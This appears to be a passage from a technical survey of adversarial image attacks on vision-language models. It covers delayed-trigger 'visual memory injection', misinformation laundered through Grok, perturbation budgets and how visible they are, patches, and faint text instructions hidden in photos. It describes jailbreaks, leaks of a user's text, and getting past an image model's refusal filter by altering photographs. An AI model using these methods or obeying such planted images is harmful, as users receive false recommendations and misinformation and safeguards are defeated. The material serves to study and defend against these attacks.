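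Images computed on MiniGPT-4 also made other open models answer more positively. On LLaVA, 47% of answers were positive, compared with 13% for clean images. That is higher than the 41% for images computed on LLaVA itself, possibly because the transfer test kept the best of ten saved versions of each image. On GPT-4o, the altered images produced slightly fewer positive answers than clean ones (23% against 28%).

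### Refusing only some questions

A target can also depend on the kind of question. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, use this to protect privacy. The person altering the photograph is its owner, who wants models to answer "Unknown" to intrusive questions, such as how old a woman in the picture is, and to answer other questions normally. Their method, ProAda, alternates between two losses:

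Loss( M(x′, q), "Unknown" ) for private questions

Loss( M(x′, q), M(x, q) ) for ordinary questions

The second target is the model's own answer to the unaltered image x. In a test on 200 photographs with 240 private and 190 ordinary questions, at a budget of 16/255, BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and kept its original answer, or one very close to it, for 92.4% of the ordinary ones. Questions used in the optimisation made up 20% of the private questions and 5% of the ordinary ones. Even if the attack worked on all of these, its success rate on unseen questions would still be about 91% for private questions and 92% for ordinary ones.

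Methods that ignore the type of question preserved between 43% and 82% of the ordinary answers. The 82% came from an image optimised only to make the model answer private questions with "Unknown". An image optimised on one kind of question therefore doesn't necessarily spoil the answers to others, even when the loss has no term for preserving them.

Like CroPA, ProAda makes the training questions harder by shifting their embedding vectors. A small classifier rejects any shift that stops a private question from looking private. In a version that weighted both losses equally, removing this check lowered success from 80.6% to 71.5% on private questions and from 95.5% to 61.7% on ordinary ones. The unchecked shifts probably moved private questions so close to ordinary ones that the image was trained to block both.

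An attacker could use the same two losses to make a model give a false answer on one subject without changing its answers on others. But Bai and colleagues' images would work poorly against an unknown model. InstructBLIP, which they hadn't used in the optimisation, answered "Unknown" to only 9.6% of private questions.

### Waiting for a topic

In the Visual Memory Injection (VMI) attack of Schlarmann and Hein, the user first asks an ordinary question about the picture, called the anchor, and gets a correct answer. Many turns later, the user raises a trigger topic and gets the attacker's message. In the stock-tip version, the anchor is "Where is this place?", the trigger is "Which stock should I buy?", and the attacker's message is to buy GameStop shares immediately.

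The attacker looks for the image x′ that maximises

ln p( correct answer | anchor, x′ ) + ln p( target | c_k, trigger, x′ )

with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255. Here c_k is the conversation before the trigger, made up of the anchor, its answer and a number of unrelated exchanges. The unrelated answers come from the model's normal behaviour and serve only as context, so nothing in the objective rewards the model for answering those questions well. The attack relies on the good behaviour learned from the anchor carrying over to them.

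If c_k always had the same length, the image might work only at that point in a conversation, so Schlarmann and Hein cycle through different lengths. The optimisation starts with just the anchor and the trigger, adds one exchange every five steps until the conversation has eight turns, and then starts again. One cycle takes 35 steps, so 2,000 steps contain about 57 cycles.

The tests used conversations of up to 27 turns: the anchor, 25 other questions and the trigger. One held-out set covered unrelated subjects, such as used cars and the rules of snooker, and another followed a user planning a holiday. The earlier answers were fixed during optimisation, but in the tests the model wrote them with the altered image in its context, so small deviations could build up over the conversation.

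As in their test on fine-tuned models, Schlarmann and Hein count a conversation as a success only if the reply to the trigger names the target and no earlier reply mentions it. The reply to the trigger must also not mention a rival product or include a warning. An image that made the model recommend GameStop at every turn would score 0% on this joint measure.

By this measure, the attack had some success on all three open models tested (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) with all four messages, even after more than 10,000 tokens of conversation. The other messages promoted a political party, a phone and an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist. The models often made up reasons to support the recommendation.

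In tests on Qwen3-VL with parts of the method removed, an image optimised for the target alone failed almost completely after the first turn and often leaked the message into unrelated replies. Adding the anchor greatly reduced the leaks, but the attack still worked only in very short conversations. Including eight turns of context improved results at all conversation lengths, and varying the number of turns worked best. Running the optimisation for 8,000 steps instead of 2,000 lowered success on the holiday conversations, a sign of overfitting.

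Keyword matching can miss subtler damage to the earlier answers. Four people who checked a sample of replies from successful conversations agreed with the measure every time and found 95.2% of the unrelated answers helpful. But in one published example, Qwen2.5-VL told a user who wanted help with email, "You cannot organize your email inbox using this picture", before giving advice. This reply passes the keyword test but might make a user wonder about the picture.

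*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) found that the original images never produced the target once the model could no longer attend to them. Images optimised for this situation still worked in roughly 80% to 90% of trials for the share and party messages, because they had influenced the internal vectors stored for later text.

With VMI, the attacker needs to know less about the prompt than in an attack on one exact question, but must still assume a topic and a likely first question. If the user never asks about shares, the attack has no effect, and Schlarmann and Hein didn't measure how often people would raise the topic. The attacker can influence the first question by choosing the picture. For two of the messages, Schlarmann and Hein used pictures of striking but little-known landmarks, which are likely to make people ask where they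 are.

Rewording both questions reduced success only slightly. The new triggers included "What is a good stock to bet on?", and the new anchors for the landmarks included "Can you identify this place?" All of these anchors still ask for the name or location, so the test does not show what happens when a user starts with something else, such as a request for a poem about the picture.

### When the attacker writes the question

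Sometimes the attacker can choose the prompt as well. On the social network X, anyone can post a picture and publicly ask the chatbot Grok about it. The attacker is then the user and deceives the people who read the exchange.

In the Laundering study, Zhang and colleagues used a false report of Elon Musk's death, a claim that no picture alone could make an honest model assert. They kept the claim out of the model's answer by asking only "who is it?", which fits both the headline that readers see and the portrait that the model perceives. The question "Who died today?" fits only the headline, so the model would check the news and reject the claim.

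This limit applies to attacks that change only what the model perceives. An attacker with the weights could compute an image that makes the model output the sentence "Elon Musk died today", just as Bailey and colleagues made a model output an advertisement for a website. Images that force a specific answer have rarely transferred to closed models, but an attacker can still use those models to spread some of the same claims by writing the question.

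The prompt's wording can also hide evidence of the attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of the painkiller Tylenol to match Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, and asked Grok 4.2 whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. Grok wrongly said no, but its long explanation mentioned Roaccutane, which could alert a reader. When they asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong answer without the explanation.

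Whether the attack works can depend on how the user words the question. The researchers altered a screenshot of an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to match a picture of Musk. When they asked who the person in the article was, five of six models named Musk in every attempt, although Ahn's name was in the headline. This kind of attack failed when the question was about what the article said. An attacker who leaves the image for other people to find, rather than posting the question themselves, can't avoid such wording.

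## The l-infinity bound: what it permits and how it affects success

Most of the attacks described so far had to keep every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original, usually 8/255 or 16/255. Any number of values can change within this limit. The same limit can barely affect one attack and make another nearly impossible.

### Three ways to measure a change

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single change. The l2 norm is its ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l0 norm is the number of values that change by any amount.

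Suppose an image has three grey pixels, and an attacker changes them by the following amounts on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to the three pixels | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8 | 8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0, +12, 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 0, +200, 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

An l-infinity limit of 8 permits only the first change, and an l2 limit of 13 permits only the second. An l0 limit of 1 permits the second and third but not the first, even though no pixel in the first changes by more than 8 levels.

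The perturbations within an l-infinity limit form a cube around the original image, and those within an l2 limit form a ball. If an image has three pixel values and both limits are 8, the ball fits inside the cube and touches the middle of each face, but the cube's corners are √3 times as far from the centre as those points. With n pixel values, the corners are √n times as far, so the difference between the two norms is very large for real images.

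### What 8/255 allows

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An l-infinity bound of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, so the attacker can choose from up to 17^150,528 images, or about 10^185,000.

If every value moves by the full amount, the l2 length of the perturbation on the scale from 0 to 1 is

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

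Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white has almost the same l2 length as the faint change to the whole image, because it changes 147 values by 1 each and √147 is about 12.1. An l2 limit of 12.2 would permit both changes, but the l-infinity limit permits only the faint one.

Another common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). A higher ratio means that the altered image is closer to the original. For values between 0 and 1,

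PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes. Since no change is larger than ε, the MSE can't exceed ε², so

PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(1 / ε)

The lowest possible peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 30.1 dB at ε = 8/255 and 24.0 dB at 16/255, and each doubling of ε lowers it by about 6 dB. An image reaches this minimum only if every pixel value changes by the full ε. If the changes are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the mean squared error is ε²/3, and the ratio at 8/255 is about 34.8 dB.

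Attacks tend to use the full perturbation budget. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the largest change in every group of attacked images was exactly the limit of 8/255, and the average l-infinity norm was only slightly lower. Nearly every image therefore had at least one value that changed by the limit or close to it, but these figures don't show how many values did.

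### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect of small changes with a linear model. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

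ε · m · n

With ε = 8/255, m = 0.001 and n = 150,528, the attacker's perturbation moves the score by ε · m · n, or about 4.7. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel out. The score then typically moves by only ε · m · √n, or about 0.012, if the weights are all about the same size. The attacker's perturbation has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both have the same l-infinity norm, l2 norm and PSNR.

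Goodfellow and his co-authors saw a similar contrast in networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

In the linear model, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The effect then grows as ε · √n, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the effect instead of quadrupling it. They proved this for many kinds of network at the start of training. In their experiments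 the pattern persisted after training, but strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients, weakened and eventually removed it.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of resolution on image classifiers. They prepared the same pictures at four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, trained separate models for each size, and measured the MSE needed to fool the most robust model on 90% of the pictures. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the required MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. For photographs of food, the typical change per value (the square root of the MSE) fell from about 4.5 levels to 1.9.

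One of their classifiers, which used a CLIP encoder, showed the same trend even though it resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The number of values that enter the encoder therefore can't fully explain the trend, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. Targeted attacks also became easier at higher resolutions, but each target was one of 10 to 30 classes, and reaching such a target is much easier than making a vision-language model write a particular sentence.

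For the 896 by 896 images that Gemma 3 accepts, a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 48.7, four times the limit for a 224 by 224 image. The lowest possible PSNR is 30.1 dB at both sizes, because it depends only on ε.

### How 8/255 became the usual limit

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first justified the l-infinity limit by the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that. They also introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by ε in a single step. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that giving every value the same limit amounts to measuring the change with the l-infinity norm.

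An ordinary image file can store a change of eight levels, so the precision argument doesn't justify a budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 for handwritten digits and justified it by legibility instead. The digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the l-infinity budgets that later became standard: 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained classifiers to resist every perturbation in a chosen set, and wanted the set to reflect how similar two images look. They adopted the l-infinity limit as a "natural notion" and left better measures of similarity to future research.

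The l-infinity limit has lasted partly because it is convenient. The projection step in PGD only has to clip each value separately, and Mądry and colleagues chose steps based on the gradient's sign because this made the step size easier to set.

Researchers also need a common budget to compare results. According to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), the claimed robustness of the defence by Mądry and colleagues covered changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3, so tests at different budgets could have given very different results. Public rankings then made these budgets harder to change, because results at a new budget would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Bailey and colleagues cite RobustBench, where the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255 rose from 65.88% in October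 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 limits the perturbation's l2 length to about 1.7. With the same budget, a 224 by 224 image gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change and a maximum l2 length seven times as large.

### One model, four goals

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey et al.) tests its four attacks on LLaVA at a range of budgets. The false fact is the claim about the Eiffel Tower, and the success measures are those described earlier.

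| Budget | Exact string | Leak the user's text | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

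The exact-string attack went from 0% success at 2/255 to 94% at 4/255. The model's behaviour probably changes less abruptly than the score, because an image that makes the model write all but one word of the sentence correctly scores zero, the same as an image that has no effect.

The false-fact attack needed a much larger perturbation budget than the exact-string attack. With 20 test questions, the difference between 5% and 10% is a single question and means little, but the rise to 70% is far too large to be chance. The exact-string attack has to produce the same output whatever the user asks, while the false-fact attack has to change the answers to some questions and leave others unchanged.

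Luo and colleagues also varied the budget when they tested CroPA, their attack for making one image work with many prompts. Its average success on OpenFlamingo rose from 45% at 8/255 to 74% at 16/255, but only to 75% at 32/255. With that last increase, success rose from 34% to 42% on captioning but fell from 70% to 59% on classification.

The budget also affected which method worked better. At 8/255, optimising on ten ordinary prompts beat CroPA on classification (56% against 48%) and captioning (6% against 3%), but at 16/255 CroPA was ahead on both. CroPA deliberately makes its training prompts harder, and a small budget may not allow a perturbation that works on them.

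### When a larger budget lowers success

A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so the best available attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Any fall in measured success must come from the attacker's search method or the objective it optimizes.

Success at leaking the user's text fell from 80% with a bound of 4/255 to 73% with a bound of 8/255. If Bailey and colleagues used the same 1,000 test prompts as they did for the exact-string attack, chance variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the drop. The optimisation probably produced a worse image at 8/255, since success rose again at 16/255.

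The drop in jailbreak success without a limit is much larger, and Bailey and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the target's opening sentence. On this account, the limit acted as regularisation by preventing too close a fit to the wrong goal.

The other columns fit this explanation. In those three attacks, the training target was close to the researchers' goal, and removing the limit never reduced success below the best bounded result. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used complete harmful answers as targets, also easily jailbroke a model with unlimited images computed on that model. But Bailey and colleagues based their explanation on reading the failed answers, not on an experiment. They could test it by training unlimited images on complete answers in their own set-up.

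### Transfer needs a larger budget

Attacks on closed models generally need a larger l-infinity bound than white-box attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports average targeted success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 image pairs.

| Budget | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
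| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Running more optimisation steps did not make up for a small perturbation bound. At 16/255, increasing the steps from 300 to 500 raised the success rate by only 2.3 percentage points, while doubling the bound raised it by 20.

The Laundering study's celebrity attack hardly ever worked at 4/255 and was much more successful at 16/255 than at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues gained at most three points by going from 15,000 to 20,000 steps, and they conclude that strong transfer between models seems to require larger perturbations. An attack on an unknown model has to add something that other models will also recognise, whereas a white-box attack can rely on a faint pattern that affects only one model.

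An attack with an easier goal can still succeed with a small budget. Zhang and colleagues asked six models to choose between a $280 Samsung watch and a $400 Apple Watch, and all preferred the Apple Watch. After the researchers altered the Apple Watch's picture to match a toy watch made of candy, using a budget of 4/255, most models changed their recommendation. The attack only had to make one product look worse than another, which is easier than making the model name a particular person, as the celebrity attack had to.

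The effect of a larger budget also depends on the target model. In the encoder-only attacks by Zini and colleagues, larger budgets raised targeted success on Granite-Vision to more than 45% but made no real difference on Phi-3.5-Vision.

### Why printed text needs a larger budget

The medicine boxes in the Laundering study needed a budget of 32/255, presumably because the models could read the print. An attacker under an l-infinity limit can't erase such high-contrast text at ordinary budgets. If a box has black letters (0) on a white background (255), an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lighten the letters to 8 and darken the background to 247, which leaves 94% of the original contrast. Even at 32/255, 75% remains. Removing the letters completely would take a budget of about 0.5, and Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker with more than that can turn any image uniformly grey. But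 letters only 16 levels lighter than their background can disappear completely at 8/255.

An attack on a medicine box therefore has to make the model misread or overlook letters that are still clearly visible. Zhang and colleagues didn't always succeed even at 32/255, and the models often mentioned the original text in their answers.

*VIP* (2025), which alters images to hide visual information from vision-language models, found that changes are most visible in uniform areas, so the same budget can have different effects within a single image. Larger budgets did not reliably hide more from the models. With no fixed limit, the method produced images of higher measured quality than with a limit of 0.2, so a budget can be a poor guide to how much an attack changes an image. A success rate at 8/255 means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal, the kind of image and its resolution.

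## Whether people notice, and other limits on the image

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes norms such as l-infinity, which limit pixel changes, as either a substitute for human perception or an arbitrary limit on what the attacker can do. Perception is what matters when an attacker plants a picture for strangers to find. How well a budget of 8/255 measures the risk of suspicion depends on who is looking and why.

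### Who has to be fooled

In the Laundering study, Zhang and colleagues define an attack as successful if the model's response serves the attacker's goal and an observer cannot distinguish the conversation from a reference that the attacker chose. They call the second condition the observer constraint. For a planted photograph, the reference is an ordinary exchange about an ordinary photograph. The definition does not mention pixels, and Zhang and colleagues introduce the l-infinity limit only later, as something an optimiser can work with.

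People can notice an attack from the model's answer as well as from the image. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, and Grok recommended the worn-out pair over a new one. But Grok also mentioned their "Air Jordan styling", which could alert anyone looking at the shoes, however tightly the pixel changes were limited.

If the user never sees the original image, the altered one only has to look ordinary and fit the topic. An auditor is harder to fool, and if a seller alters a product photo so that shopping assistants recommend the product, a person or a program may inspect the photo after a complaint. Zhang and colleagues say this attacker needs plausible deniability, meaning that the photo should look like a routine upload.

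An automated auditor might catch the alteration if asked directly about manipulation. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT a computer-generated portrait next to an altered copy, and the models described the two pictures as showing different people. When the researchers then asked which picture had been manipulated, every model chose the altered one and pointed to visible noise.

A user attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to hide changes to the image, but a user trying to get past a content filter may still have to limit them. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused to make new pictures of public figures from their photographs. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten such people to match computer-generated faces, and the model then accepted 86% of 100 requests. In most of the results they checked, the new picture still clearly showed the public figure. This attacker can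 leave visible noise in the photograph, but the face must stay recognizable, which limits how far the image can change.

### Close in pixels, different to the eye

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that an l-infinity limit is an imperfect measure of visibility, because some pairs of images that look alike fall outside it and some pairs within it look different.

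Shifting a photograph by one pixel can break the limit. If the photograph shows a white window frame (pixel value 250) against a dark wall (10), the shift changes some values along the edge of the frame by 240 levels. That is 30 times a budget of 8/255, yet hardly anyone would notice. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from other researchers' work where slight shifts and rotations made a classifier mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The altered images still looked much like the originals, but their l-infinity distance from the originals was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed.

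*SSTA* (2023) describes an attack that also works by spatial transformation. More than 20 people compared the attacked images with the originals. They had 100 seconds for each judgement and could zoom in. In 89% of about 1,000 judgements, they considered the image unmodified.

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether changes within a limit can alter what people see. They ran online studies in which 399 people chose from ten labels for each image. One group saw clean images, another saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered within the same limit to fool people too. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, the third group named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. The researchers also found images within published l2 and l-infinity limits that people saw differently from the originals.

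These results come from thumbnails no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers were trying to mislead people, which an attacker who plants a photograph wants to avoid. Sharif and colleagues stress that the attacks in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible. Their test also measures whether an image keeps its content, not whether it arouses suspicion, and someone can correctly label a picture as a horse but still think it looks odd.

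### What viewers notice at common budgets

Zhang and colleagues admit that their attacks are not fully imperceptible. Even at 4/255 or 8/255, images computed on CLIP encoders tend to contain visible features, especially at high resolution. The changes were barely noticeable in some pictures but more apparent in others, such as a screenshot of a news article. The researchers did nothing to hide the changes beyond capping the l-infinity norm. They argue that an attack can still be effective if it fools only some viewers, since a false story may spread before anyone corrects it.

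Two studies with human viewers give very different figures for the same perturbation budget. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether single photographs of birds had been altered. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the attacks targeted ordinary image classifiers. Viewers spotted more than 80% of the altered images at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes.

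Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could spot images altered by M-Attack-V2, their attack on closed vision-language models. Each viewer sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images. Viewers identified 42% of the altered images when the perturbation limit was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255.

Differences in study design may explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants what a strongly altered image looks like. Their survey also included five versions of each photograph, four of them altered, so participants could learn what a clean version looked like. The studies also used different attacks and pictures, and a perturbation that looks like coloured static on a plain sky may be invisible in foliage.

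A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. If viewers call 25% of clean images altered, then flagging 27.4% of altered ones is hardly better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues report that viewers made more mistakes on clean images in the 8/255 test than in the 16/255 test, so some of the 27.4% were probably lucky guesses.

In both studies, the researchers told people to look for alterations. Someone who downloads a holiday picture has no such warning and would probably notice less. An auditor who already suspects fraud is more like the study participants.

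### One budget, different visibility

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 they thought most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each version of M-Attack. These figures only rank the methods and can't be read as detection rates, because all 40 images were altered, although the researchers had told participants that half were clean, and having to pick 20 fixed the overall rate at 50%. The ranking does show that the budget alone doesn't determine how visible an attack is.

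*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that adversarial attacks are imperceptible. It reports visible artefacts when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

Many researchers report perceptual metrics instead of asking people. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the structure of two images and gives identical ones a score of 1. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports an SSIM of 0.990 for its attack on LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255 and calls the result visually indistinguishable from the original. It also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels per pixel value and is only about 4 dB above the lowest ratio possible at this budget. The attack therefore seems to have used much of its budget despite the high SSIM. A high SSIM is a poor substitute for asking people, since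 Zhao and colleagues' viewers flagged 42% of a different attack's images at the same budget.

*How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a standard way to test whether people notice attacks that are not bounded by a norm. Participants take a 13-minute online test. It first screens out people with colour blindness, whose answers would make most attacks seem less visible than they are. Participants must then find the altered image in at least five of six pairs, which someone guessing would do about 11% of the time. Those who pass rate images on a continuous scale, which captures finer differences than a yes-or-no answer. A shared test would make it easier to compare results such as Redgrave and Czajka's with Zhao and colleagues'.

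### Attacks that few people would see

If viewers nearly always miss the smallest changes, a white-box attacker would like to succeed with a budget of 1/255 or 2/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make Qwen3-VL see a different object at these budgets. Qwen3-VL's language model receives four sequences of visual tokens, and each position in a sequence corresponds to a fixed region of the picture. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

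the average over s and i of cos( f_s,i(x′), f_s,i(target) )

where f_s,i is the token at position i in sequence s. Each part of the original therefore has to resemble the same part of the target picture. Like other embedding-matching attacks, this one needs no user prompt.

A trial succeeded only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. The table gives results for 469 image pairs.

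| Budget | Model confirms the target is present | Model passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

An attack that dictated an answer to one question passed all three tests in only about 24% of trials, and raising its perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255 didn't help. It often made the model mention the target but was poor at making it deny the original object.

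At 4/255, the model sometimes combined the original and target images in its answer. In one example, the original showed a dog on sunlit stone steps and the target showed a tabby cat. The model described the cat lying on the steps. Such an answer might be more convincing than a description of the target alone, because everything except the animal matches what the user sees.

Video needed even smaller changes. With a budget of 1/255, which lets each value change by at most one level, the attack passed all three tests in 35.9% of trials. Qwen3-VL builds each video token from two frames, which gives the attacker twice as many values per token and may partly explain the difference.

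These attacks are harder to use than their tiny budgets suggest. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not require the images to survive compression or resizing, and a website that recompresses uploads could easily wipe out changes of one level. In the videos, they altered only the frames that the model samples, so the attack depends on the victim's software sampling at the same rate. They present the budgets as the amount of change needed to alter what the model sees, without the extra margin that a usable attack would need.

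### Controlling only part of the screen

An attacker who controls one picture in a screenshot can change only that part of the image, but may be able to change its pixels by any amount. Bailey and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with square patches. Some patches stayed in one place, while others were placed at random each time, during both optimisation and testing.

| Patch | Share of the image | Exact string | Leak the user's text |
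|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 60 pixels wide | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed, 80 pixels wide | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed, 100 pixels wide | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Random position, 120 pixels wide | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Random position, 160 pixels wide | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Random position, 200 pixels wide | 80% | 99% | 36% |

A patch in a fixed position had to cover only 7% of the image to make the model output a chosen sentence, but a patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half. The encoder's fixed grid may explain the difference, as it did for M-Attack's crops, because a pattern tuned to one alignment with the grid may fail at another. The patches trained in random positions developed recognisable text and objects, which fits this explanation because a word or an object looks much the same wherever the grid lines fall.

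An advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels takes up 3.6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, which is close to the size at which the attack failed even in a fixed position. The comparison is rough because newer models process screenshots at much higher resolution than LLaVA, so they turn the same advertisement into more visual tokens.

An attack on perception may need less space. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch". They had replaced one product's picture with an image of a toy watch made of candy, altered to match an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the toy and called it "more premium" than its competitors. The researchers gave no success rate for this single demonstration, but they changed only one picture on a crowded page. Nearby text seems to protect a model best when it contains the information the model would otherwise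 take from the picture, as in the news screenshots, where altering only the photograph failed.

### Instructions in plain sight

An attacker can also write an instruction for the model to read. For their printed signs and bags, Ling and colleagues had a language model write candidate instructions and kept the ones that an open vision-language model read most accurately. They then tested six models on a small vehicle with a camera and counted an attack as successful when the output contained the attacker's chosen word. Success rates ranged from 80% to 98%.

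The text has to be large enough to read. In distance tests, the success rate fell from 81–99% at one metre to 5–36% at five metres. People can read the text too, and ten volunteers gave it the top score for legibility at close range. The object carrying the text, such as a paper bag or a poster, disguises the attack because it belongs in the scene. The legibility scores don't measure whether passers-by would find the text suspicious.

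Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, instead hid written instructions in photographs, under the same l-infinity limits that pixel attacks use. The method searches a photograph for areas of even colour, where faint letters are easiest for a model to read, and changes the colour values of the letters' pixels by ε. The target model, a LLaVA model with 72 billion parameters, had to choose a pet's breed from four options. The hidden text was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer.

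Calculating gradients through such a large model required too much compute, so Zhu compared the text with two transfer attacks. One used a smaller LLaVA model to dictate the answer, and the other matched the vision encoder's output for the wrong breed. The table shows each attack's best result, measured by how often the model gave the attacker's chosen breed.

| Budget | Faint text | Answer dictated on a smaller model | Encoder matching |
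|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 9.4% | 12.6% |

Without an attack, the model chose a wrong breed 9% of the time, so it would pick any particular wrong option about 3% of the time. The transfer attacks therefore achieved little, while the text worked well and took far less computing. But the pixel attacks were fairly weak. They ran for 50 and 400 steps, compared with 15,000 in the Laundering study, and each used only one surrogate. The result shows that faint text can beat a low-compute pixel attack, but not that it can beat the best one.

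Faint text also works only if the model follows it. In Zhu's preliminary tests, all the models could read a clearly visible instruction, but the smaller ones didn't follow it. Zhu calls the hidden text covert and supports this with an example image. People may notice the text more easily than expected from the perturbation budget, because the method puts letters in uniform areas, where *VIP* found that changes are most visible.

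Attackers can combine text with gradient-based pixel changes. Cisco researchers started with instructions too blurred for people to read, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*. They then used four public embedding models to compute small pixel changes that helped closed models recover the text without making it clearer to people. On heavily blurred images, success against Claude rose from 0% to 28%. GPT-4o could also read more of the text, but its safety training blocked most of the requests. An attacker could hide such text in a web banner or a document preview for an AI agent to read.

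### Would an attacker bother with pixels?

Zhang and colleagues accept that attackers can often use something simpler, such as a sticker or an unusual picture, but they argue that attackers can achieve some goals only if the viewer suspects nothing. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real, a visible instruction to call it fake would reveal the attack.

Zhu's results weaken this reply because hidden text might also go unnoticed. Pixel attacks on perception still have one advantage over text, which is that they contain no request for the model to refuse. GPT-4o could block the requests in Cisco's blurred images because it recognised them, whereas a model that mistakes a cheap watch for a Rolex is accurately reporting what it perceives.

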